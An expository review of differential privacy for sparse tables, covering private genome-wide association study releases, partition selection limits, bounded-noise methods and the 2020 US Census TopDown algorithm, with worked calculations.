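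Dobra, Erosheva and Fienberg (2001), in *Disclosure Limitation Methods Based on Bounds for Large Contingency Tables*, applied this approach to a survey of disability among people aged 65 and over. Its 16 yes/no attributes produce 65,536 cells, of which 95% are empty and 1,729 contain one person. They allowed a set of margins only if, for every cell with one or two people, the highest and lowest possible counts differed by at least 3. Under this rule, the agency could publish all 120 two-way margins, 547 of the 560 three-way margins and 1,566 of the 1,820 four-way margins without adding noise.

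This is far more accurate than anything the noisy mechanism achieved, and a user who fits a model to exact margins gets the same result as from the full table. But the margins that a good model needs may not be safe to publish. In *Algebraic Statistics and Contingency Table Problems*, Dobra, Fienberg and colleagues studied a table of 48,842 people from US survey data, in which 361 cells contained one person. For one reasonable model, the necessary margins narrowed the possible counts in 74 of these cells to ranges with a width of 5 or less, which they considered a substantial risk. They also found that publishing three large margins of the mildew table would leave only 30 possible full tables.

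An agency cannot safely decide on each request for a margin separately, because each margin it publishes may make others unsafe to publish, and even a refusal can reveal something about the data. Dobra, Erosheva and Fienberg therefore suggest choosing all the margins at once.

The main disadvantage of exact margins is that they guarantee no protection against readers with outside information. The calculated ranges apply only to a reader who knows nothing about the people in the table except what the agency has published. If an exact margin gives the number of people in a small town with a certain disability, a reader who knows the status of everyone there except one person can work out whether that person has it, even if the range for every cell in the full table is wide. Differential privacy limits what even this reader can learn about that person.

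Aleksandra Slavković, who had helped develop the exact approach, acknowledged this weakness in *Partial Information Releases for Confidential Contingency Table Entries* (2009). She wrote that an intruder with only modest outside knowledge can learn sensitive information, and that agencies need to consider more rigorous definitions of privacy, such as differential privacy.

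## What did they find on aggregate genomic databases?

Fienberg and Slavković also took up the problem that Homer and colleagues had created for geneticists. In *Privacy Preserving GWAS Data Sharing* (2011), Fienberg, Slavković and Uhler proposed ways to publish the results of genome-wide association studies (GWAS) with differential privacy, and tested them on simulated studies and on data about hair length in 685 dogs. Uhler, Slavković and Fienberg gave the full account in *Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing for Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2013). They thought Homer and colleagues had exaggerated their claims, but a guarantee that holds against any attacker would make that dispute irrelevant. They concluded that publishers could release some results this way, but that finding the SNPs behind a disease might take an unrealistic number of participants. In *Scalable Privacy-Preserving Data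 Sharing Methodology for Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2014), Yu, Fienberg and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion using data from patients with Crohn's disease.

### One person in every table

Everyone carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of the less common variant at a SNP. A study can therefore summarize each SNP in a table with three rows and two columns. Uhler and colleagues modeled this example on the SNP most strongly linked to hair length in the dogs:

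| Copies of the less common variant | Controls | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 20 |
| 1 | 18 | 28 |
| 2 | 10 | 52 |

This table is small and dense, so a publisher could add noise to its six cells without much harm. But a GWAS produces one such table for every SNP, and every participant appears in all of them. Replacing one person's genome can change two counts by 1 in each table. For M tables the sensitivity is therefore 2M, and the noise added to every cell has scale 2M/ε. With 10,000 SNPs and ε = 1, the scale is 20,000, even if only 5,000 people took part.

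The same thing happens to minor allele frequencies, which Homer and colleagues used in their attack. In a study of N people, half of them cases, replacing one case can shift the average among cases by at most 2/N. Over M SNPs, the shifts add up to at most 2M/N, so the noise needs a scale of 2M/(Nε).

For one SNP, 5,000 people and epsilon = 1, this scale is 0.0004, which is harmless because the sampling error of a frequency of 0.3 among 2,500 cases is about 0.0065. The noise exceeds the sampling error at about a dozen SNPs. At 10,000 SNPs, its scale is 4, while the frequency itself lies between 0 and 0.5. Reducing the scale to 0.01 for that many SNPs would require two million participants.

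Gaussian noise grows only with the square root of the number of SNPs. In the same study, it would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 if the publisher accepted a delta of one in a million. This is much less than Laplace noise but still too much to be useful. Some growth is expected, because the attack by Homer and colleagues also gets stronger with more SNPs.

### Where to add the noise

Geneticists often want to know only which SNPs are associated with the disease, so Uhler and colleagues focused on test results. For each SNP they calculated the chi-square statistic, which is 60 for the dog table above. If a SNP is unrelated to the disease, the statistic averages 2 and exceeds 6 about 5% of the time. A publisher can add noise to the cell counts before calculating the statistic, to the statistic itself, or to the p-value, which is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large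 by chance.

Adding noise to p-values failed. One person can change a p-value by about 0.5, so at epsilon = 0.1 the noise has a scale of about 5, while p-values only range from 0 to 1. More than 90% of the small p-values would land outside that range, and the publisher would have to replace them with exactly 0 or 1. Uhler and colleagues added noise to 500 p-values below 0.05 and 500 above it, then tried every cutoff for telling the two groups apart. At every epsilon they tested, from 0.1 to 0.4, the cutoffs did not do much better than guessing.

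Adding noise to the statistic works better. Uhler and colleagues proved that one person can change it by at most 4N/(N + 2), which is just under 4 in a study of any realistic size. But for a SNP that is really associated with the disease, the statistic grows in proportion to the size of the study. In a study of 2,000 dogs with the same proportions as in the table, it would be 600 instead of 60, and the noise would be the same.

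They also derived the distribution of the noisy statistic, so that researchers can allow for the noise when they test for an association. By their formula, the 5% threshold for one SNP rises from 6 to about 12 at epsilon = 1 and to about 94 at epsilon = 0.1. So for a real association to reach the threshold on average, a study would need about twice as many people at epsilon = 1 and about 16 times as many at epsilon = 0.1.

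They also proved that noise on the cell counts should stop affecting the statistic in a large enough study. To find out how large, they simulated tables with no association. With 10,000 people, the noisy statistic did not follow the theoretical distribution. At epsilon = 0.1, for instance, the noise adds about 1 to a statistic that should average 2. With 100,000 people the theory worked well, except in a table where only four people had one of the genotypes, split into cells of 1 and 3. Noise with a scale of 20 overwhelms such cells no matter how many people are in the other rows.

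Uhler and colleagues therefore preferred to add noise to the statistic, although the two methods performed fairly similarly in their simulations of real associations. Simmons and Berger (2016), in *Realizing privacy preserving genome-wide association studies*, found the opposite for a related statistic, the allelic test. This test compares how many copies of each variant the cases and controls carry. On data from a study of rheumatoid arthritis, adding noise to the counts gave far smaller errors than adding it to the statistic. They suggest this is because the allelic test has four cells instead of six.

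Another likely reason is that noise added to a statistic must be large enough to hide the most that one person could change it in any possible table. For the chi-square statistic, that limit is 4, and it comes from a table in which the genotype predicts the disease almost perfectly. For the allelic test in the arthritis study, the limit is about 8. But if a SNP in that study has a frequency of 0.3 and a statistic of 40, one person can change the statistic by only about 1. At epsilon = 1, noise added to the counts would change the statistic by a standard deviation of about 1.7, compared with about 12 for noise added to the statistic directly. In large studies of common variants with weak effects, it may therefore be better to add noise to the counts.

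### Choosing the top SNPs

A GWAS normally reports the most significant SNPs out of hundreds of thousands. The choice of SNPs needs protection too, so a publisher can't pick them from the exact data and add noise only to their statistics. Adding enough noise to publish all the statistics would be safe, but with 10,000 SNPs the noise would need a scale of about 40,000/ε.

Uhler and colleagues adapted an existing algorithm for finding frequent patterns in data. To release the top M SNPs, the publisher adds noise with a scale of about 16M/ε to every statistic and picks the M largest results. The publisher then discards these noisy values, adds fresh noise with a scale of about 8M/ε to the true statistics of the chosen SNPs, and publishes the results. Choosing the SNPs uses half of epsilon, and releasing their statistics uses the other half. For M = 3, the noise in the first step has a scale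 of 48/ε, about 800 times smaller than 40,000/ε.

The number of candidates still matters, because each SNP with no association could be selected by chance. Among K such SNPs, the largest noise value is typically around ln(K/2) times the noise scale, which is about 8.5 times the scale for 10,000 SNPs and about 12 times for 400,000.

To see how many people this takes, Uhler and colleagues simulated studies with about 10,000 SNPs, two of which caused the disease. They asked for the top three SNPs and counted how often these included both causes. Without noise, they always did. At epsilon = 0.4, the studies needed about 20,000 people when the variants had a frequency of 0.4, and about 50,000 when the frequency was 0.25. The simulations only tested studies of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 people, so the true requirements could be noticeably lower.

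Their 2012 preprint gives much smaller numbers for the same test, about 7,500 and 10,000 people. A rough calculation supports the published ones. At epsilon = 0.4 the noise in the first step has a scale of 120, so both causes are likely to make the top three only if their statistics exceed about 1,000. The paper describes two example tables as comparable to the causative SNPs, and these give the following statistics:

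| People in the study | Statistic at frequency 0.4 | Statistic at frequency 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 560 | 280 |
| 10,000 | 750 | 375 |
| 20,000 | 1,500 | 750 |
| 50,000 | 3,750 | 1,875 |

Uhler and colleagues attributed the difference between the two frequencies to sparseness. They wrote that a lower frequency makes the table sparser, and that sparse tables need a lot of noise, as Fienberg and colleagues had found in 2010. This explanation doesn't fit their own experiment well. In a study of 20,000 people, the smallest cell of the example table for frequency 0.25 would contain about 600 people. The algorithm also adds the noise to the statistic, so the noise doesn't depend on the cells. The rarer variant needs more people because its statistic is half as large for the same number of participants, which would make it harder to detect even without noise.

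### The variants that nobody tested

Truly sparse tables occur in genetics, but these experiments excluded them. The proof that one person can change the statistic by at most 4 assumes that every genotype occurs at least once in the study. Uhler and colleagues justified this assumption by noting that geneticists usually remove SNPs with a minor allele frequency below 0.05.

In a population that mates at random, about 1 person in 400 has two copies of a variant with a frequency of 0.05. A study of 5,000 people would include about 12 such people. At a frequency of 0.01, only 1 person in 10,000 has two copies, so most studies of this size would have an empty row. Uhler and colleagues also simulated studies with a frequency of 0.1, but their test of the top three SNPs covers only 0.25 and 0.4.

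Removing rare SNPs also reduces privacy somewhat if the publisher identifies them from the study's own data. The publisher could avoid this by using frequencies from a public reference population instead.

Sparse tables also arise when researchers look for SNPs that affect a disease only in combination. Two SNPs have nine genotype combinations. If both variants have a frequency of 0.25, only about 4 people in 1,000 carry two copies of each, and these are split between cases and controls. Uhler and colleagues thought publishing simple summaries would not be enough here. They proposed choosing a few SNPs with the noisy algorithm, then fitting a logistic regression, a standard model for yes/no outcomes, and adding noise within the fitting procedure. They proved that this satisfies differential privacy but had not yet applied it to real data.

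### The Crohn's disease study

Yu and colleagues extended the method to studies with unequal numbers of cases and controls and applied it to Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium data on 1,748 people with Crohn's disease and 2,938 controls. With these group sizes, the chi-square statistic has a sensitivity of 4.27. They also considered an attacker who already knows all the controls' genotypes, so that only the cases need protection, but this hardly reduced the sensitivity.

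They measured utility as the share of the true top M SNPs that the noisy algorithm found, averaged over 50 runs. They also tried a version that draws SNPs at random, with a probability that increases exponentially with each SNP's statistic. This version always did better than the one that adds Laplace noise. They concluded that their approach works effectively on human data and that its output resembles that of an ordinary GWAS.

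The numbers don't support this at low values of epsilon. For M = 5 and epsilon = 1, the noise added when choosing the SNPs has a scale of 4 × 5 × 4.27, or about 85. The six largest statistics in the study were 61, 54, 54, 52, 48 and 34. Among the 3,882 SNPs in the test, the largest noise value would typically be around 650. The best SNP would have about a 1 in 400 chance of making the published list of five, only twice the chance of a SNP with no association. In about 99% of runs, the list would contain none of the true top five. Even if the publisher knew the right SNPs, the noise on the statistics published for them would have a scale of about 43.

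The second version has the same problem, because its probabilities depend on the same ratio of 61 to 85. By a rough calculation from these statistics, it would find about a third of the top five at epsilon = 10 and nearly all of them at epsilon = 20. But epsilon = 20 allows an observer's odds to change by a factor of almost 500 million, which is practically no guarantee of privacy.

The test was also easier than a real release. Yu and colleagues kept all the SNPs with p-values below 0.00001 but only a random 1% of the others. With the roughly 386,000 SNPs that this sample represents, the second version would find only about half of the top five at epsilon = 20. Asking for the top five also made the test easier, as they noted, because the statistic drops from 48 for the fifth SNP to 34 for the sixth.

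A larger study would help a great deal because, with the same proportions of cases and controls, the true statistics would grow with the number of people while the noise stayed the same. At epsilon = 1, the algorithm could reliably find the top five of all 386,000 SNPs in a study about 25 times as large, with roughly 120,000 people, about 44,000 of them with Crohn's disease.

### A score with less noise

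In 2013, the computer scientists Johnson and Shmatikov proposed a better way to choose SNPs, which Yu and colleagues later compared with their own. The publisher first sets a threshold for significance. Each significant SNP gets a score equal to the number of people whose data would have to change before it stopped being significant. SNPs below the threshold get zero or a negative score, and those further from significance score lower. The publisher then draws SNPs at random, strongly favoring high scores.

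Replacing one person changes such a score by at most 1. With one of the thresholds that Yu and colleagues tried, the best Crohn's SNP had a score of 69, or 69 times the sensitivity, while its chi-square statistic of 61 was only about 14 times that statistic's sensitivity. The scores can therefore separate the SNPs much more clearly at the same epsilon, and at epsilon = 1 Johnson and Shmatikov's method clearly outperformed the others.

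The score doesn't always rank the SNPs in the same order as the statistic. In the Crohn's data, the SNP with the fourth-largest statistic had a higher score than the SNP with the second-largest. So when Yu and colleagues asked for the top three, Johnson and Shmatikov's method could find only two of them on average, however large epsilon was. Calculating the scores was also slow.

Simmons and Berger largely solved both problems. They used a tenth of epsilon to estimate a good threshold from the data, which brought the two rankings closer together, and found a way to calculate the exact scores for all SNPs in about three seconds. Their arthritis data covered 893 cases, 1,244 controls and 62,441 SNPs, after they removed SNPs with frequencies below 0.05. Their method found far more of the top SNPs than either version from Yu and colleagues. However, they used values of epsilon up to 30 to show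 its performance for 10 or 15 SNPs. They wrote that biomedical researchers had been slow to adopt differential privacy, perhaps mainly because it made their results so much less useful.

### Protecting only the disease status

Some researchers have obtained better results by offering a weaker privacy guarantee. Simmons, Sahinalp and Berger (2016), in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving GWASs in Heterogeneous Human Populations*, treated everyone's genotype as fixed and protected only whether each person has the disease. The publisher can then use the actual genotypes to calculate how much one person could change each result, without allowing for extreme tables that could arise only with other genotypes.

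On a version of the same arthritis data, they found the top three or five SNPs with nearly perfect accuracy at an epsilon of 1 to 2. Their method also corrects for differences in ancestry, which can otherwise produce false associations. For example, the gene that lets adults digest milk would appear to affect height, because it is more common in northern Europe than in East Asia and northern Europeans are taller on average.

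The weaker guarantee doesn't hide who took part. In their preprint, Simmons and colleagues argue that this matters little for hospital records, where taking part reveals only that the hospital has someone's genotype on file. It matters more in a study that recruits only people with a stigmatizing condition, because taking part reveals the condition.

If only the disease status is protected, the publisher can also release results for every SNP. The publisher can randomize each person's status once and calculate all the statistics from the randomized data. The guarantee for the disease status stays the same however many SNPs there are, because the publisher never uses the true statuses again.

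In the simplest version, with epsilon = 1, each person's status has a 73% chance of staying the same and otherwise flips. If half the participants are cases, this reduces the chi-square statistic of an associated SNP to about 21% of its original value. To compensate, a study would need about five times as many people, regardless of how many SNPs it published.

This works much worse for a rare disease. If 1,000 of 100,000 participants are ill, about 730 of them keep their status, but about 26,600 healthy people become false cases. The statistic falls to about 1% of its original value, and the study would need nearly 100 times as many people. The false cases have the same effect as the false people in empty cells of a sparse table.

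The most promising recent work also randomizes the traits that a study examines. In *GOPHER*, Nandi, Neel and Cho (2025) say that earlier methods either add too much noise or release only a few results. They optimize the randomization, which may avoid part of the loss in the simple version. They report accurate statistics for the whole genome in a range of datasets from UK Biobank, a health database whose size, about half a million people, probably helps.

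*DP-SNP-TIHMM* (2025) describes another approach, a differentially private model that produces artificial genomes instead of statistics. Its review of earlier work shows that direct releases of SNPs have been small. One method released up to 50 SNPs and another 1,000, while the public 1000 Genomes Project lists more than 107,000 on chromosome X alone.

### Is "it fails on sparse data" a fair summary?

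Uhler and colleagues wrote that releasing simple summary statistics is problematic for "bigger and sparse data". Their experiments provide much more evidence about size than about sparsity. Most of their tables were dense, and adding noise to the chi-square statistic for a single SNP did little harm in a study of a few thousand people. The noise did serious harm when they published results for many SNPs or selected a few SNPs out of thousands. A study of only common variants, with hundreds of people in every cell, would have the same problem.

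The clearest evidence about sparseness is the simulated table in which four of 100,000 people had one of the genotypes. Adding noise to the cell counts made the test unreliable. This agrees with the results on contingency tables, but it is one example and covers only one of the three places where noise can be added. The genomic papers offer no direct evidence on rare variants, where sparse tables are most common. They do give a reason to expect unreliable results there, because a rare variant usually produces a smaller statistic while the noise stays the same size.

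Genomic studies can be far larger than the contingency tables that Yang and colleagues tested. In 2013, Uhler and colleagues called the sample sizes they needed unrealistic, but UK Biobank alone is now about ten times larger than the 50,000 people in their most demanding case. A biobank of that size could support private lists of the top SNPs for common diseases, but it would contain only about 50 cases of a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

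## Can a better algorithm avoid the loss?

A better algorithm can avoid part of the loss. Since the tests by Fienberg and colleagues, computer scientists have found ways to add less noise to margins and large counts, and to publish sparse tables without processing every empty cell. But no differentially private algorithm can reliably show which cells hold only a few people unless it also shows many empty cells as occupied. This limit follows from the definition of differential privacy, so it applies to future algorithms too.

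### The smallest cell that a publisher can show

Suppose a company wants to count its customers by phone model. It has no complete list of models, so it takes the list from its customers' data. If only one customer owns a certain model, listing that model in the published table shows that this customer is in the data, no matter how much noise is added to the count. The company therefore needs a private way to decide which models may appear in the table. Computer scientists call this step partition selection.

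The company could instead fix the list of models in advance. It would then have to publish a noisy count for every model on the list, including those nobody owns, and leave out any model not on it. Nobody can write such a list for search queries or web addresses.

Desfontaines, Voss and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially private partition selection*, found the best possible rule for tables in which each person falls into one cell. They write π(n) for the probability that a cell with n people appears in the published table. An empty cell never appears, so π(0) = 0. The privacy guarantee limits how much one additional person can change this probability:

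π(n + 1) ≤ e^ε × π(n) + δ

A cell with one person can therefore appear with probability at most δ. Each further person multiplies the limit by e^ε and adds δ, which gives

π(n) ≤ δ × (e^(nε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

Once the probability is above roughly a quarter (at epsilon = 1), a different constraint takes over. The guarantee also covers the event that the cell is missing, so each additional person can reduce the chance of that by a factor of only about e^ε. With epsilon = 1 and a delta of one in a million, the two constraints together give these limits:

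| People in the cell | Highest possible chance that the cell appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.009% |
| 10 | 1.3% |
| 12 | 9.5% |
| 13 | 26% |
| 14 | 70% |
| 15 | 89% |
| 20 | 99.9% |

The rule from Desfontaines and colleagues publishes each cell with the highest probability the privacy guarantee allows. They prove that no rule can publish more cells on average, even if its decisions are based on the whole table. In a table like the million-cell example, where 1,000 people are each alone in a cell, the best rule would publish nothing at least 99.9% of the time.

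A larger epsilon helps small groups but not people who are alone in their cells. At epsilon = 10, a cell with three people almost always appears, while a cell with one person still appears at most one time in a million. Only a larger delta would raise that limit, and a delta of one in a thousand would let the publisher expose one in a thousand of these people. If delta is zero, the publisher may not release any cell.

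Strengthening the guarantee by lowering epsilon quickly raises the required cell size. At epsilon = 0.1, a cell needs about 109 people to have an even chance of appearing. Lowering delta has a smaller effect, and at epsilon = 1, reducing it from one in a million to one in a billion adds only about seven people.

Based on these limits, little of the loss was due to the older method, which adds Laplace noise to the count in each occupied cell and publishes the noisy counts above a threshold. At epsilon = 1, a cell needs 14.1 people for an even chance of being published under the older method and 13.7 under the best rule. The improvement is larger at epsilon = 0.1, where the requirement falls from 132 people to 109.

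All these figures assume that the guarantee covers adding or removing one person. If it must cover replacing one person's data with another's, the publisher can run the same rule with half the epsilon and half the delta. At epsilon = 1, an even chance then requires about 27 people.

Publishers usually want to show the count as well. Desfontaines and colleagues do this with whole-number noise that has a fixed maximum, which is 14 in the example above. The publisher adds this noise to every occupied cell and publishes only the noisy counts above 14. The noise can't lift an empty cell above 14, so skipping empty cells reveals nothing. With this method, a cell needs about one more person to have the same chance of appearing.

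The problem becomes harder when one person can be in several cells, such as a customer with three phones. The publisher can divide epsilon and delta by three, but a cell then needs about 40 people to have an even chance of being published. Desfontaines and colleagues recommend this method for up to three cells per person, and Gaussian noise with a threshold for four or more. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (Harrison and Manurangsi, 2026) shows that there may be no single best rule, because the rule that publishes the most cells on one dataset can publish fewer than another rule on a different dataset. Harrison and Manurangsi still improved two of the best existing algorithms by replacing the Gaussian noise with their own selection rule. Their rule does not produce counts, and they found that a rule that also publishes counts cannot perform as well.

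### What if the publisher accepts some false cells?

Partition selection requires that empty cells never appear. A publisher could relax this and let some appear, as long as the published table stays reasonably short. Balcer and Vadhan (2018), in *Differential Privacy on Finite Computers*, proved that small counts must then have larger errors than ordinary Laplace noise causes.

The argument starts with a table of *d* cells in which everyone is in the same cell. Suppose an algorithm keeps the error in any given cell within *a* people at least half the time. If about 2*a* people moved to another cell, the algorithm would have to show at least *a* people there at least half the time. Moving them back changes the data of only 2*a* people, so the privacy guarantee requires the algorithm to still show at least *a* people in that cell, now empty, with a probability of at least roughly e^(−2*a*ε)/2.

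The same is true of every other empty cell, so on average the table would contain about d × e^(−2aε)/2 false cells. If the algorithm never publishes more than k nonempty cells, a cannot be too small. Allowing for delta and for the number of people n, the proof gives

a ≥ ½ × min{ ln(d/4k)/ε − 1, ln(ε/4δ)/ε − 1, n }

In other words, the error an algorithm must allow for in a single cell grows with the logarithm of the number of cells or of 1/δ, whichever is smaller, and shrinks as epsilon grows. Suppose 3,000 people answer ten questions with ten possible answers each, which makes ten billion cells. With epsilon = 1, delta = 0 and at most 3,000 nonempty cells in the output, the allowed error a must be at least 6.3. Balcer and Vadhan define the privacy guarantee by replacing one person's data. Under the same guarantee, Laplace noise on every cell would keep the error in any given cell within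 1.4 half the time.

The bound concerns the worst case, which is a small cell that the algorithm may have to drop. Cells well above the threshold can still have errors of ordinary size. The required size also grows slowly because of the logarithm. There are more than 10^36 possible web addresses of up to 20 characters, but the logarithm of this number is only about six times that of a million.

*Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Near-Linear Deterministic Time* (Kerschbaum, Lee and Wu, 2025) describes an algorithm that reaches this limit, up to a constant factor, with delta = 0. The algorithm adds noise to the occupied cells and keeps those whose noisy counts exceed a threshold. It then adds randomly chosen cells until the list has as many cells as there are people, which hides how many real cells passed, and draws fresh noise for every cell on the list. If each person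 in a sparse table is alone in a cell, almost all the cells on the list will be random ones.

Balcer and Vadhan already had an algorithm with errors of this size, but its running time grew with roughly the square of the number of people. The newer algorithm's advantage is speed, since its running time is almost proportional to the number of people.

The bound does not apply to dense output, so Balcer and Vadhan publish a short formula for calculating a noisy count for any cell. This restores the accuracy of ordinary Laplace noise, up to a constant factor, without a file that lists every cell. Looking up a count takes longer when the data covers more people, but Aumüller, Lebeda and Pagh (2021) largely solved this problem with a different compact format in *Differentially Private Sparse Vectors with Low Error, Optimal Space, and Fast Access*. These methods make huge sparse tables practical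 to store and search. But as with Laplace noise, someone who looks through all the cells will still find nonzero counts in cells that are actually empty.

### What better algorithms recover

Better algorithms can improve margins and other sums more. Cormode, Procopiuc and colleagues (2018), in *Accurate and Efficient Private Release of Datacubes*, fit the noise to the questions users will ask. Many earlier methods, including the one by Barak and colleagues, choose a set of quantities to measure, add the same amount of noise to each, and calculate the answers from the noisy results. Cormode and colleagues vary the amount of noise between quantities and combine overlapping measurements.

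Their example has three yes/no attributes, A, B and C. The publisher wants the two counts for A and the four counts for A and B together. Each person appears in both tables, so equal Laplace noise has a variance of 8/ε² per count, or 48/ε² for all six. Giving the A table four ninths of ε and the other table five ninths reduces the total variance slightly, to 46.2/ε².

The larger gain comes from using both tables for each answer. The number of people with A = 0 is also the sum of two counts in the larger table. Averaging the direct measurement with this sum reduces the variance of the estimate to 5.8/ε², and similar combinations work for the other counts. The total variance falls to 34.6/ε², which is 28% less than at the start, with the same privacy guarantee.

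This 28% reduction in variance reduces the typical error by only about 15%. At epsilon = 1, each count would still have a standard deviation of about 2.4, which is small relative to a count of 500 but almost as large as a count of 3. Finding the best possible set of quantities could reduce the error further, but when Cormode and colleagues wrote, the known method for doing this was impractical for tables with more than a few tens of cells.

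Another approach is to measure only a few margins and fit a model to them. The algorithm by Hardt and colleagues, which outperformed Barak's, starts with a table that spreads everyone evenly across its cells. It then uses a little of epsilon to find a question for which the current table is inaccurate, measures the true answer with noise, and adjusts the table to fit. It repeats these steps for a limited number of rounds.

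The ten-question survey of 3,000 people shows why the selection matters. It has 45 two-way margins, each with 100 cells that average 30 people. Measuring all 45 margins at epsilon = 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 64. If the publisher used half of epsilon to choose five margins and half to measure them, the standard deviation would be about 14, but the other 40 relationships would have to come from the model.

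PrivBayes, a method from 2014, also relies on selected margins. Li, Karwa and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Privacy Preserving Algorithm to Release Sparse High-Dimensional Histograms* that it uses these margins to build a network showing which attributes depend on which others, then draws artificial records from the network. They argue that PrivBayes still adds too much noise when the margins themselves are sparse, because it adds Laplace noise to their empty cells.

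Li and colleagues tried to avoid this with stability-based histograms, another name for the older thresholding method, which leaves empty cells empty. When they applied the method directly to 3,000 simulated records in ten billion cells, it preserved nothing, even at epsilon = 10.

They therefore applied the method to smaller tables. For each attribute, they chose the few other attributes that predict it best and counted how often each of its values occurred with each combination of values of those attributes. This pools records that differ only in less informative attributes, so the counts are larger. They then added noise, deleted small counts, and generated artificial records from the resulting tables.

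The error is the sum of the differences between the original and artificial counts over all cells. An empty table would have an error of 3,000. At epsilon = 0.5 and a delta of one in 10,000, the private method had an average error of 1,430. Drawing 3,000 records at random from the original data, with no privacy protection, gave an error of 1,101.

These results look too good. The method divides epsilon and delta among ten attributes, so by Li and colleagues' formula each pooled cell would need about 489 people to pass the threshold. With 3,000 records, at most six cells per attribute could be that large. The method would work only if the data were very concentrated, but in that case the direct method should have preserved many cells at epsilon = 10, where its threshold is only about 3. The exact calculation by Cormode and colleagues is better evidence of how much a better algorithm can gain.

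All these methods rely on larger counts. A margin adds up many small cells, a model estimates the details from the margins, and a threshold keeps the cells that are already large. None of these methods helps when the important information is in one small cell.

For example, suppose 100 people in a population of one million have a rare disease, and 200 work in a certain trade. A model that uses only these totals and assumes the two are unrelated predicts 0.02 people with both. If five workers in the trade have the disease, this could be an important cluster, but the model's prediction stays the same because the totals do. An algorithm that selects margins by the size of their discrepancies will probably choose others first, because five people make little difference in a dataset of a million. A threshold of 14 will usually delete the cell.

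A publisher who already suspected a link could count this one combination at epsilon = 1, adding noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, and would probably notice the cluster. Finding it among thousands of possible combinations is harder. If only one worker had the disease, even the targeted count could not reliably show it, because the guarantee is meant to hide any one person.

### Changing the guarantee

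Some proposals gain accuracy by changing what the publisher promises. Laplace noise occasionally produces very large errors. At epsilon = 1, about 45 in every million cells would be off by more than 10 people, which is a nuisance in a census. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (Bach, 2020) argues for noise with a fixed maximum. The European Statistical System recommended one such method, the cell key method, for the 2021 census. It takes the noise from a lookup table, so a count of the same group of people always receives the same noise and nobody can remove it by averaging repeated answers.

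If the noise has a fixed maximum, delta cannot be zero. Suppose the noise never exceeds 5, and a county with 40 patients, including Anna, publishes a count of 45. An observer who knows the other 39 patients can be certain that Anna is also a patient, because without her the published count could be at most 44. Delta must therefore be at least the probability of the largest possible error.

The maximum has to be fairly large to keep this probability small. With the noise Desfontaines and colleagues use, at epsilon = 1, a maximum of 14 gives a delta of about 0.4 in a million, while a maximum of 5 gives about 0.3%. If an agency published 100 counts that include Anna, with independent noise and a maximum of 5, the chance that at least one would reveal her to this observer would be about 27%.

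Bach, who works at the EU's statistical office but writes in a personal capacity, considers such risks manageable because the agency decides in advance which tables to publish. The EU census program has 103 tables. The number must stay limited because an attacker with enough different counts can reconstruct most of a dataset if the maximum error is small compared with the square root of the number of people. Bounded noise also does little to make the smallest counts reliable. If the error can be as large as 5, a published count of 3 could mean anything from 0 to 8 people.

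Random differential privacy, which Hall, Rinaldo and Wasserman proposed in 2011, weakens the guarantee in another way. Ordinary differential privacy protects any person who could possibly join the data, including someone with a combination of traits that nobody else has. The random version protects a person drawn from the same population as everyone else, and allows a small chance that the protection fails. If new people rarely fall into empty cells, the publisher can leave those cells at zero instead of adding noise that creates false people.

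The drawback falls on unusual people, who are the most likely to be alone in a cell. The method is also least useful for the sparsest tables. The chance that the next person added will fall into an empty cell is roughly the share of people already in the table who are alone in their cells. If that share is half, the publisher can't treat people who fall into empty cells as rare exceptions.

A more recent proposal gives members of larger groups stronger protection. With ordinary noise, a count of 10,000 is far more accurate than most users need. In 2023, Pujol and Desfontaines asked whether a publisher could strengthen the guarantee for people in large counts by adding more noise to those counts. *Better Privacy Guarantees for Larger Groups* (Fitzsimons, 2026) shows that this is possible and what its limits are.

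The method adds a small constant, such as 1, to the count, takes the logarithm, adds Gaussian noise and converts the result back. One additional person changes the logarithm of a count of n by about 1/n, so the same noise hides a member of a large group much better than a member of a small one. Fitzsimons uses a variant of differential privacy in which the method's privacy loss falls in proportion to 1/n². In the usual form of differential privacy, with delta fixed, epsilon falls roughly in proportion to 1/n for large groups.

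If the average error may be up to 10% of the count, the formulas give the following guarantees at a delta of one in a million:

| People in the group | Average error, at most | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 119 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.08 |

Members of a group of 1,000 have excellent protection, but a person alone in a group has practically none. Allowing an average error of up to 50% would still leave that person with an epsilon of about 14. Large counts also become less accurate than they would be with ordinary Laplace noise, which at epsilon = 1 would have an average error of 1 for any group size.

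Fitzsimons also proves that no method can do fundamentally better. If a published count is accurate to within a fixed percentage, an observer can tell a group of 10 from a group of 20, which is possible only if the members' individual privacy losses are large enough. For any such method, the privacy loss can't fall faster than 1/n² as the group size n grows.

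## How have large public releases of sparse data fared?

The US Census Bureau, Facebook and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, have all released very large sparse tables with differential privacy. The Census Bureau adjusted its noisy counts so that they described a possible population. Facebook left its noisy counts as they were, and the Wikimedia Foundation deleted those below a threshold. Each approach made small counts less useful in a different way.

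### The 2020 US census

States draw their voting districts from census tables that give the number of people in every census block by race, Hispanic origin, voting age and type of housing. A block is the smallest area in the census, often a city block. In *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022) describe the system they developed to protect these tables. Each of about 5.9 million blocks has one cell for each of 2,016 possible combinations of characteristics, for a total of about 11.9 billion cells. The census counted about 331 million people, so at least 97% of the cells are empty.

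The Bureau's TopDown algorithm takes separate noisy counts at six levels (the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks), because if noise had been added only to the blocks, the errors would have accumulated in county and state totals. At each level it can measure the total population, margins such as race by voting age, and the detailed cells. The noise is drawn from a Gaussian distribution restricted to whole numbers.

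The algorithm then starts with the nation. It finds the table without negative counts that best fits the noisy national counts, rounds it to whole numbers and treats it as final. Next it finds state tables that fit the noisy state counts and add up to the national table. It does the same for the counties in each state, and so on down to the blocks. The result is a list of artificial people that the Bureau's existing software can turn into consistent tables. The Bureau had to adjust the noisy counts because that software could not handle negative or fractional people.

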